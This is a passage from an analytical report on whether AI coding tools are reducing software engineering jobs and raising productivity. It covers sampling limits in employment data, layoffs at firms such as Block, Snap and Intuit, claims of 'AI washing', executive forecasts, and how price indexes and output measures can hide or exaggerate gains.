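ADP's main sample leaves out recent start-ups, as firm comparisons often do, although national totals should include them. It covers only firms that were ADP clients throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026, which excludes any company founded after that period began. Few of the firms have under ten employees. If small new companies are hiring young engineers to build products that used to cost too much, as the Ramp results might suggest, this sample would miss them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that ADP's clients may not reflect the formation of new businesses. The sample also excludes part-time staff and the self-employed. About 30% of the records had no job title, and the researchers filled these in where they could from the same person's other records.

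The household survey does cover new firms and self-employed programmers, but its sample is too small to follow 22-year-old developers reliably, and it depends on respondents' descriptions of their own job and industry. It also seems to have missed some recent employment growth. Between March 2023 and March 2024, it showed total employment rising by 0.3%, while the employer survey showed 1.2%. Crane and Soto corrected for this by multiplying coders' share of employment in the household survey by the employer survey's total. This works only if the household survey misses coders and other workers at the same rate.

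Neither source counts engineers whom American companies employ abroad. When a firm moves programming work to India, American coder employment falls just as it would if AI took over the work, even if the firm's own headcount doesn't change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their results for young workers broadly held up when they took outsourcing into account. Crane and Soto leave open whether offshore coding suppliers are more vulnerable to AI.

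## What software companies report: layoffs, hiring and forecasts

Companies can explain why they cut or added staff, which national statistics don't show, but they also have reasons to present those decisions favorably. For example, a chief executive who credits AI with a layoff is telling shareholders that the firm will be cheaper to run. Later reporting and accounts from former employees are often more informative than the announcement.

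### Block: fewer staff and higher profits

Block employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that the company had grown much faster than its revenue. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert based partly on Business Insider's reporting. In February 2026 Dorsey announced a further cut, from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and for the first time gave AI as the reason. Roughly two-fifths of the decline since 2023 came before that announcement.

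Dorsey told shareholders that "intelligence tools" had changed what it takes to build and run a company. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) had reported that up to 10% of staff could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews, as part of a broader overhaul. About 1,000 of the 4,000 jobs may therefore have been at risk already. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traces the restructuring to 2024, when the share price was lagging.

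Some employees disputed Dorsey's explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who turned down a 75% raise and resigned from Block. She wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone but that she saw "very limited gains in productivity".

If Block had cut too many jobs in February, it would probably have needed to rehire. By mid-March it had taken back at least four people, including one dismissed through a clerical error, according to Shopifreaks' *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs* (2026). But in November it cut more jobs, in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Block cited "better tools to handle routine tasks" in its internal message but did not name AI.

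Block's adjusted operating income in the third quarter was $923 million, up 92%, or about $442 million, from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to consumer lending. Payroll savings probably helped too. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, and if those savings were fully in place, they would have contributed about half of the quarter's increase. But a company can lend more and pay fewer people without producing more software. The claim that Block ships products faster rests mainly on Dorsey's word. If the company had thousands more employees than it needed, its layoffs are poor evidence about AI in either direction.

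### Snap, Intuit and Klarna

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts and that Snap had made a loss in every full year since it went public in 2017. They also note that 150 of the lost jobs were in a variety of roles in the augmented-reality division, whereas AI-driven cuts should fall on programmers and similar staff throughout a company. The investor's campaign is stronger evidence against Spiegel's explanation, because the other 850 or so cuts could still have fallen on programmers and similar staff across the company.

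Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May. A CNBC report cited by Narayanan and Kapoor put this at 17% of the workforce, which implies a fall from about 18,000 employees to 15,000. The press connected the cuts to AI because Intuit announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same time. The chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management and too many coordination jobs.

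By December, according to Qué!, Dorsey was giving much the same explanation for Block's cuts. Both companies had removed managers, but one credited AI and the other denied that it played any part. AI could be an indirect cause of both cuts if smaller teams need less coordination. But companies were removing layers of management long before AI, so the loss of these jobs doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

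The Swedish payments company Klarna is often cited as a firm that replaced people with AI and then reversed the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor list the need to rehire as one of the risks of layoffs and link to a May 2025 Forbes report on Klarna's reversal. The reversal mostly concerned customer service, so it is weak evidence about engineers.

It is unclear how common such reversals are. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) covers a survey in which 52% of American and British workers had encountered "AI rebounding", in which people return after AI displaced them. But many workers can encounter the same returning colleague, so the figure doesn't show how many companies rehired or how many jobs came back.

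### A consultancy that hired its first developers

P3 Adaptive, a data consultancy with 50 employees, fits the optimistic account better. It hired its first traditional software developer in January 2026 and a second in April, and it expected to hire a third by the end of the year, according to *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, by its chief executive (Collie, 2026).

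Collie's firm had long wanted to build custom web portals and mobile apps for its clients, but it couldn't afford the three developers this would have taken. Collie estimates that AI makes one developer about as productive as three. At that rate, the firm can get the same work for one salary. This makes it an example of the new kind of employer that Levie predicted.

The threefold figure is doubtful. Collie attributes it to research by METR and Anthropic, but METR's trials measured much smaller gains, although METR thinks its most recent estimates are too low. Collie also runs a business that sells AI services, and gives no figures for revenue from the new work. The case also does not show that clients' standards rose, since the firm already had the ambition and AI made it affordable to act on.

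Many firms would have to do the same to affect total employment. Collie contrasts P3 Adaptive with Meta, which announced in April that it was cutting 8,000 employees and cancelling 6,000 vacancies. To offset the 8,000 cuts alone, 4,000 consultancies would have to hire two people each, although not everyone Meta dismissed was a developer. Collie expects large companies to cut faster than new employers hire over the next few quarters, and developer employment to recover afterwards.

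### AI developers as the extreme case

If AI could already replace engineers on a large scale, the companies that build it should be the first to need fewer of them. But Anthropic was still recruiting engineers in January 2026, when, according to Nolan, its CEO Dario Amodei predicted that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish.

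Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This is evidence that engineers remain involved, but it doesn't show how much of their labour the company needs, because a change that takes a minute of an engineer's attention counts the same as one that takes a day.

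OpenAI's agents can finish a growing share of its research work alone. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which are probably well above OpenAI's own costs.

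Even so, few other employers come close to that level of use. The median OpenAI researcher uses more AI in a day than the average American firm plans to buy for an employee in a year. American firms expect to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, according to a survey by Barrero, Bloom and colleagues in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. More than half expect to spend $200 or less per employee.

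Continued hiring at such companies is limited evidence for the hiring paradox, even though they automate more than anyone else, because they don't face the same financial limits as an ordinary software firm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, 1% of that remaining cash would pay for about 2,600 engineers for a year. Anthropic can therefore hire people long before customers pay for what they make.

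Anthropic also has an unusual reason to employ engineers, because it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. A team that found a way to do the same work with 1% less computing would save $8 billion, enough to justify many salaries even if AI wrote all the code. Few software firms have a cost that engineers could reduce so profitably.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in that they sell the technology other companies are adopting, so their sales grow as AI spreads, whether or not cheaper code makes customers want more software. Some of that revenue may come from budgets that used to pay employees. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. An AI developer could therefore be hiring while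 its customers slow their own hiring.

### Blaming AI for ordinary cuts

Critics use the term "AI washing" for attributing layoffs to AI when the real causes are weak finances or earlier over-hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor found this in every case they examined of engineering layoffs attributed to AI. They cite a Resume Templates survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is received better than citing financial problems. They also quote J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who says that nine out of ten companies planning such layoffs tell him they don't have a tested AI application ready to do the work.

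New York's layoff notices give partial evidence of whether AI is contributing to job cuts. Employers there have to notify the state of closures and mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether AI contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so.

| Source | Period | Layoffs attributed to AI |
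|---|---|---|
| New York notices | March 2025 to May 2026 | 46 of about 25,000 workers (0.2%) |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | January to November 2026 | 142,393 of 692,510 announced cuts (21%) |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 |

The first two figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, although both depend on what employers say. The gap is unlikely to come from the New York notices covering only one state and a partly different period. A better explanation is that employers have different incentives with each audience. Telling investors about AI can raise the share price, as it did at Block, while ticking a box on a government form doesn't and may attract unwelcome attention. Employers probably exaggerate AI's role to investors and understate it to the state, so the New York figure is good evidence that companies are inconsistent, but not that AI's true share is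 0.2%.

The notices also don't measure AI's effect on hiring, and neither do the other two counts. None of them would include the 6,000 vacancies that Meta cancelled.

Even at face value, the Goldman Sachs count is small, averaging about 5,000 layoffs a month, compared with the 1.6 million people American employers laid off in September 2026. In June, the bank's economists estimated that AI was reducing employment by a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That estimate comes from a model rather than company announcements, so it can include jobs that firms never filled.

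The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. The count then jumped to 20,992 in November, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Challenger figures, although Lichtenberg, going by the earlier drop, wrote in early December that it had gone flat. The swings reflect when a few large companies announce cuts. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

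Much of the November increase came from outside the software industry. Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, were now citing AI as a reason for cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons that month, 44% fewer than a year earlier. But in the first eleven months of 2026 they announced 178,450, up 16% and more than any other industry, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

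### What executives expect

Many companies cut jobs before AI has replaced any work. A Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, published in January 2026 and cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, found that 21% had made large cuts to headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

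A firm that lays off staff in anticipation of AI savings doesn't yet know how much labour AI will save or how much more its customers will want. If AI saves less than expected or demand grows, the firm may have to hire again. Early layoffs are therefore weak evidence that output expectations have failed to protect jobs.

Barrero, Yotzov and their co-authors found smaller effects in a study issued in February 2026 and based on data from late 2025. In that study, 78% of American firms were using AI, but executives reported little impact so far on productivity or employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 2.25% and lower headcount by 1.2%.

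Together these two forecasts imply how much extra output executives expect. If productivity means output per worker, total output changes by a factor of

1.0225 × 0.988 ≈ 1.010,

or about 1%. If firms wanted no more output than before, headcount would fall by 2.2%. Executives therefore expect extra output to absorb a little under half of the labour AI saves. In the simplest model from the theory section, that corresponds to a price elasticity of about 0.46, less than half of what would keep headcount steady.

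This is one of the few direct indications of how far managers think demand will rise, but it covers firms in every industry, and software firms may expect more growth. Barrero and colleagues also think the employment forecast is too pessimistic for the economy as a whole, because it leaves out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and the spending that higher productivity and incomes would generate. In their March 2026 survey, executives expected AI to reduce hiring of graduates by 0.8% and of other workers by 1.1% over the next twelve months.

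De Lima, Johnston and Malin at S&P Global used a different measure, the percentage of firms that added staff because of AI minus the percentage that cut staff because of it. Worldwide, the balance was −5 points over the past year, and firms expected it to be −2 points over the next. The measure can't be converted into a number of jobs because it doesn't include how many jobs each firm added or cut.

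The balance also varies with firm size. Small firms expected +3 points over the next year, medium-sized firms +2 and large firms −13. Because each large firm employs more people, the effect on jobs could be considerably worse than the overall balance of −2 indicates. The pattern is similar among Ramp's customers, where small firms that spent heavily on AI grew and larger firms that used it less did not. De Lima and colleagues found that small firms often use AI to take on more work with the same team, which lets them concentrate hiring on growth.

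Between January 2025 and January 2026, headcount fell at 994 of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large firms worldwide, and rose at only 153. De Lima and colleagues conclude that AI can't be the sole cause of such a widespread decline. In a related survey, only 24% of organisations said their AI projects aimed to reduce headcount, while 64% aimed to make processes more efficient. But a more efficient process can need fewer people, so these stated aims are a poor guide to whether headcount will fall.

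### Layoffs that may be waiting for a recession

Goldman Sachs thinks firms have mostly postponed the cuts. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the full transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In August 2025, the bank estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7%. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so the increase doesn't come from a more optimistic view of the technology. The forecast covers all occupations and counts people who lose their current jobs, many of whom would find new ones.

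Briggs's evidence on timing is more relevant to software firms. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew, but it fell sharply in recessions and did not recover afterwards. Briggs also found that employment in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. A growing firm can afford to keep people it may no longer need, but a downturn forces it to decide whether to keep them.

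Managers may also have personal reasons to put off layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites several from the political writer Richard Hanania, including having people to boss around, having someone to share the blame with, and avoiding guilt about dismissing anyone. Hanania's list is speculation, but if it is even partly right, some headcount that looks like a response to rising demand is due to organisational inertia.

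In its November outlook, Goldman Sachs forecast no recession in 2027 and expected AI displacement to have a larger effect only in later years. The economy has weakened since. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and the government lowered its job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. One month of job losses isn't enough to establish a recession, but a longer slump would show whether software firms still want all the engineers they kept while business was good.

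## Productivity measurement: how rising standards can hide the gain

A software firm deciding how many engineers to keep has to judge how much more they produce with AI, and the answer depends heavily on how it measures output. For example, a firm with 100 engineers might earn $20 million a year from subscriptions to one program. AI then doubles the number of features the engineers ship. The firm keeps all 100 engineers, and its subscription price and number of subscribers stay the same.

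Features per engineer have doubled, but revenue per engineer is still $200,000. A manager could use the first figure to argue that 50 engineers would be enough, and a sceptic could use the second to argue that AI had achieved nothing. Economists prefer to measure real output per hour, which is revenue divided by a *deflator* (a price index that ideally allows for changes in quality) and then by hours worked. At this firm, real output per hour could have risen by 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the improvement the deflator includes.

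### What firms count

| Measure | What it counts | How staff or managers can inflate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text added or changed | Accept an agent's longer version | Hard problems with short solutions |
| Pull requests | Proposed or accepted changes | Split one change into several | The difficulty of each change |
| Finished tasks | Items closed on a task list | Define smaller tasks | More careful work on the same task |
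| Releases | Versions made available to users | Release the same work in smaller pieces | How much each version improves the program |
| Revenue per employee | Sales divided by staff | Replace employees with contractors | Improvements that customers get at no extra charge |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses AI models to estimate how much work went into code changes, and tells them that lines of code are a weak signal. An engineer can quickly do a mechanical 500-line renaming, but a 60-line change to code that coordinates several simultaneous processes can take a day.

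Even useful extra code doesn't raise output one for one. In July, METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code would mean for researchers at Anthropic if AI helped them with nothing else. Suppose they spent half their time coding before AI, and research output depends equally on code and on everything else. Output then rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and it could be even lower if the new code is more verbose than the old.

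Counting pull requests or tasks avoids rewarding long-winded code, but people can change the size of each one. He et al. found no sign that engineers were splitting up their work to meet a target, but engineers at another firm might do so. A check on task length, like Chen and Stratton's, can still miss cases where people work more carefully. The features in the example can also differ in size, from a new button to a new tax calculator.

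Releases are closer to what customers receive than code is, but many firms make them on a fixed schedule. A firm that releases every Tuesday makes 52 releases a year whether each contains five improvements or ten. Some of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases may therefore come from extra content in each release.

Revenue per employee is harder for engineers to manipulate, but managers can easily change it. If the example firm replaced 20 of its engineers with contractors doing the same work, revenue per engineer would rise from $200,000 to $250,000. The measure also leaves out what the firm pays for AI. If the firm spends $2 million a year on coding agents, it has $2 million less for pay and profit, but revenue per engineer stays the same.

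The growth of AI companies makes revenue per employee harder to interpret for the software industry as a whole. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the industry's gross output. Their sales can raise the industry's average revenue per employee even if the figure stays the same at other firms, such as those that make accounting software.

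### Why time saved overstates value

Many estimates of AI's benefit compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI. This works well if people do the same tasks as before, but they tend to do more of the tasks that AI makes faster. In May, METR (2026) distinguished three measures of the gain and showed how much they can differ.

In METR's example, an engineer has eight hours a day for writing documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer wants a balance of the two, so METR measures the value of a day's work as the square root of the product of the two counts. The best plan is to spend half the day on each, which gives 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests without AI, and 4 of each with it.

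| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old work | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 124% |
| Time saved on the new work | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 200% |

The first measure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The last is too high because it counts all four pull requests as worth five hours each, although the engineer wrote fewer than one a day when each took that long. The true gain lies between the two if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks on that basis. METR warns that people often choose based on how much they think AI helps, which can be wrong.

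METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an engineer spends an hour with AI building a dashboard that would have taken 16 hours by hand. An estimate of time saved would count 15 hours. But the engineer wouldn't have built the dashboard by hand, so it was worth less than 16 hours of work, and perhaps little more than one. Much of the extra work that Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 was of this kind.

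Epoch AI's analysis of the public code for OpenAI's Codex shows the same problem in real data. The analysis covered 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. For each one, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each day that 41 core contributors worked on the code.

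In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days contained at least 24 hours of such work, more than anyone could have done by hand. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. It fell to about 1% in the second half of 2025, so the clear growth came in 2026. Even in the latest quarter, three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours of work.

The estimates are rough. The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. More accurate estimates would still not measure value. Epoch AI calls its results an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. When someone did 30 hours' worth of work in a ten-hour day, OpenAI didn't save 20 hours of wages, because it would not have paid for most of those hours.

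The same error can affect estimates for the whole economy. According to METR, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic calculated that people use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and finish them about five times as fast, which implies a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR considers this too high because people bring Claude the jobs it does well. For example, a translator who finishes one paragraph five times as fast with Claude may not see the same gain across all their work.

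METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in another study, a survey published in May that defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This is closer to what a firm needs to know than hours saved, but it doesn't measure what a customer would pay for.

### How a price index treats a better product

According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates labour productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. If the example firm's engineers work 2,000 hours a year each, the firm earns $100 per hour of their time. The revenue and the hours don't change, so the gain in real output depends entirely on the price index:

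| Recorded improvement in the program | Price after adjusting for quality | Real output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | $100 |
| 20% | −17% | $120 |
| 50% | −33% | $150 |
| 100% | −50% | $200 |

The bottom row isn't necessarily right. Doubling the number of features doesn't make a program twice as good if most subscribers never use the new ones. The top row could be accurate for a firm that added only useless features.

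A price index is supposed to follow the price of the same product over time. When the product changes, statisticians try to separate the part of a price change that reflects better quality from the part that is inflation. For producer prices, BLS often bases this adjustment on what the improvement cost the seller. If a manufacturer raises a machine's price by $300 after adding a better motor that costs $200 more to make, BLS counts $200 as higher quality and $100 as inflation.

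Valuing improvements by their cost is least informative when AI makes them cheap. The example firm doubled its features with the same 100 engineers, so the new features cost it almost nothing extra. This method would put the firm near the top row, however much customers liked the features.

With the hedonic method, statisticians estimate what buyers pay for a feature by comparing the prices of products with and without it. This works well for computers, whose memory and speed are easy to list. Software features are harder to compare, and competition can remove the price differences the method relies on. If every accounting program adds automatic invoicing at no extra charge, statisticians can't use price differences to estimate what the feature is worth. Subscription software also improves through frequent small updates under the same name, so a price collector may not notice that the product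 has changed.

Software prices have been rising, which Carollo and colleagues suggest may partly reflect new AI features. If a subscription goes from $100 to $110 because it now includes an AI assistant, an index that treats the whole increase as inflation will record no extra output. That is correct if customers didn't want the assistant, but if it is worth the extra $10 to them, real output has grown by 10%. The rise also fits poorly with the claim that cheaper code creates demand by lowering prices, because buyers aren't yet seeing lower prices on average.

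Even a small error in a price index can distort measured productivity growth. In BLS's August estimate for the second quarter of 2026, prices in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and real output at 1.7%, so output in current dollars grew by about 8.8%. If prices had actually risen by 6.0%, real output would have grown by about 2.7%, and productivity by about 2.4% instead of the estimated 1.4%.

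An error in software prices doesn't always carry through to the national total. If a shop treats its accounting subscription as a running expense, the subscription is an input to the shop's own output. When the price index misses an improvement in the software, the software firm's measured output is too low and the shop's is too high, and the two errors roughly cancel. Measured productivity is then too low for the software industry but about right for the country. The errors don't cancel when a household buys the program, or when a business buys it as a long-term investment.

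The way hours are counted can also hide or exaggerate a gain. BLS removes paid holidays from its count and adds off-the-clock work, using answers from the household survey. If the engineers in the example had also begun working evenings, raising their hours by 10%, a doubling of real output would be an 82% gain per hour. Revenue per engineer would show neither the added output nor the added hours.

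### Software that firms write for themselves

Many engineers write software for their employer's own use, such as a bank's loan-processing system. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, treats such software as investment. The software has no market price, so BEA values it largely by what it cost to make, which is mostly the pay of the people who wrote it.

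Suppose the 100 engineers work for a bank instead of a software company, and that employing them costs $20 million a year. The recorded investment follows the bank's spending:

| What the bank does with AI | Software produced | Recorded investment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 100 features | $20m |
| Keeps all its engineers | 200 features | $20m |
| Keeps half its engineers | 100 features | $10m |
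| Keeps all its engineers and pays $2m for AI | 200 features | $22m |

A bank that responds to AI by expecting twice as much from the same team appears to have gained nothing. One that halves the team appears to be investing half as much, although it gets as much new software as before. A bank that spends $2 million on useless AI tools would appear to be investing 10% more.

Converting these figures into real terms may not help much. If the price index follows engineers' pay and pay rises by 3%, the team's cost and the index both rise by 3%, so real investment is unchanged. An index based partly on the prices of purchased software would record some of the gain, but only to the extent that those prices are adjusted for quality.

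Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most engineers work in-house outside the software industry, so this gap could be large, although some of those engineers work on products that their employers sell. Part of the gain should eventually appear elsewhere. If the bank's new software lets its staff process more loans per hour, the bank's productivity rises. But the national accounts won't show that AI was responsible. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain that they have to estimate AI's effects indirectly because the accounts have no separate line for it.

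### Benefits that no price captures

Suppose the example firm's $20 million comes from 10,000 subscribers who pay $2,000 each. The new features save each subscriber ten hours a year, and subscribers value their time at $50 an hour. Together they gain $5 million a year, but the firm's revenue doesn't change.

If the subscribers are businesses, their staff can use the ten hours for other work, and the benefit may appear in the businesses' own output. If they are households doing their personal accounts, GDP doesn't count the saved time. For a free program without advertising, even a perfect price index couldn't capture the improvement, because revenue is zero before and after it.

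Such benefits are easy to exaggerate. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that readers gained only modestly from the surge in new e-books, which shows that a large increase in supply can be worth little. Users can also lose time when a program they know well changes its menus every week, and prices don't reflect that loss either. The $5 million helps justify the engineers' jobs only if subscribers stay or pay more because of it.

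### The productivity J-curve

A firm may also have to reorganise before AI becomes useful. Measured productivity falls while the firm spends time on new processes and training, which statistics mostly record as a cost rather than an investment, and rises later when those changes increase output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

Suppose the example firm used to ship 100 features a year. In the first year with AI, 20 engineers stop working on features and build automatic tests so that agents can change the program safely. The other 80 engineers ship 80 features. Measured by features, productivity has fallen by 20%, although the firm also has a valuable new testing system. In the second year, all 100 engineers work on features and ship 150. Measured productivity is 88% higher than in the first year but only 50% above its original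 level, and part of the gain comes from the testing system. Standard measures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

Some of the early loss may be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses, using surveys from 2017 and 2021. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were about 1.3 percentage points less productive. Plants that expected to benefit were more likely to adopt AI, and correcting for this raised the estimated loss to about 60 percentage points.

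That loss is implausibly large for a typical plant, and the method doesn't show that a typical plant suffered it. The estimate applies to plants whose use of AI depended on finding people with the right skills. It also assumes that a shortage of those skills affects productivity only through AI, but a plant that can't find AI specialists may have other problems.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to disruption on the factory floor, and less to uncounted investment. Plants accumulated more half-finished goods, and some older ones stopped monitoring their production targets, which accounted for about a third of the older plants' losses. Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 later grew faster in revenue, productivity and employment, but that comparison includes only firms that survived. The study covers factories and an earlier generation of AI, so its figures don't apply to software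 firms. It does show that managers can't safely assume a fall in output reflects uncounted investment.

Jason Furman thinks companies are at different stages with the current generation of AI. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) reports that he said in July that some firms had become less productive because they had hired many people to work out how to use AI. He said most firms had not yet adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had achieved significant gains.

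A firm with no productivity gain can cite the J-curve for a long time by saying that it is still investing. The explanation becomes less convincing if productivity hasn't risen a few years after the firm finished reorganising. Coding agents spread through large companies only in 2025 and 2026, so it is too early to apply that test.

### American productivity in 2026

| Period | Growth in nonfarm business productivity (yearly rate) |
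|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Average since 1947 | 2.1% |

The initial estimate of US productivity growth for the second quarter was 1.4%, and 金融界's *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026) gives the revised figure. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.6%. That was the fastest growth in a year, but over the full year productivity grew by only 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has therefore been clearly better than in the 2010s but no better than the average since the Second World War. Most of these figures come from BLS.

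The recent pickup in productivity looks stronger when measured from a later starting date. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) puts business productivity growth at 2.5% a year since early 2023, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022 but below the 3.3% of the 1996 to 2004 technology boom. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% to higher investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment, nearly double their earlier contribution. These factors therefore explain roughly 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration.

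The remaining growth is closer to what economists call *total factor productivity*, the gain in firms' output that extra labour and equipment can't explain. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth* concludes that the recent improvement reflects better tools for workers, without the broader gains that total factor productivity measures. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that by his calculations total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

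Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, attributes the acceleration in productivity growth to firms shedding surplus staff they had kept during the pandemic. 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises Luck's analysis, in which none of six measures of industries' AI adoption helped explain productivity growth. Luck also finds that growth in capital slowed, whereas the San Francisco Fed attributes a larger share of growth to investment than before. They may disagree partly because Luck compares recent years with 2013 to 2019, while the San Francisco Fed's comparison goes back to 2005.

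Timing also counts against AI as the original cause of the acceleration. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) points out that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Carollo and colleagues likewise think it mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI spread. Neither argument rules out a growing contribution from AI now. In an August 2026 paper for EIG, Syverson says the data don't yet show for certain whether AI is having an economy-wide effect.

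The estimates that do credit AI with raising productivity are modest. Furman thinks it may have added about half a percentage point since 2019, which would be roughly a thirtieth of the 14% or so that productivity grew over that period. *AI’s Productivity Is Finally Hitting the Real Economy* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the St. Louis Fed. Workers reported time savings from generative AI equal to 1.6% of all American work hours, which would imply a productivity gain of up to 1.3% between ChatGPT's release and 2025. The actual gain could be smaller, because workers may spend some of the saved time relaxing at work and may overestimate how much time they saved.

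The St. Louis Fed also found that industries reporting 1% more time saved had productivity growth 2.7% further above their earlier trend. Time savings alone can't easily explain a gain more than twice as large. Industries that were already improving quickly may have adopted AI sooner, and the correlation of 0.32 means time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

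In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Both can be true because a large gain in one occupation can be hard to see in a national total. Coders make up about 3.7% of American employment. If their output per hour rose by 20% and the statistics fully captured it, national productivity would rise by about 0.7%, or somewhat more because coders earn above-average pay. Spread over three years, that would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, less than the revision to the second-quarter figure. National statistics therefore can't show whether software engineers have become much more productive.

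### Errors in both directions

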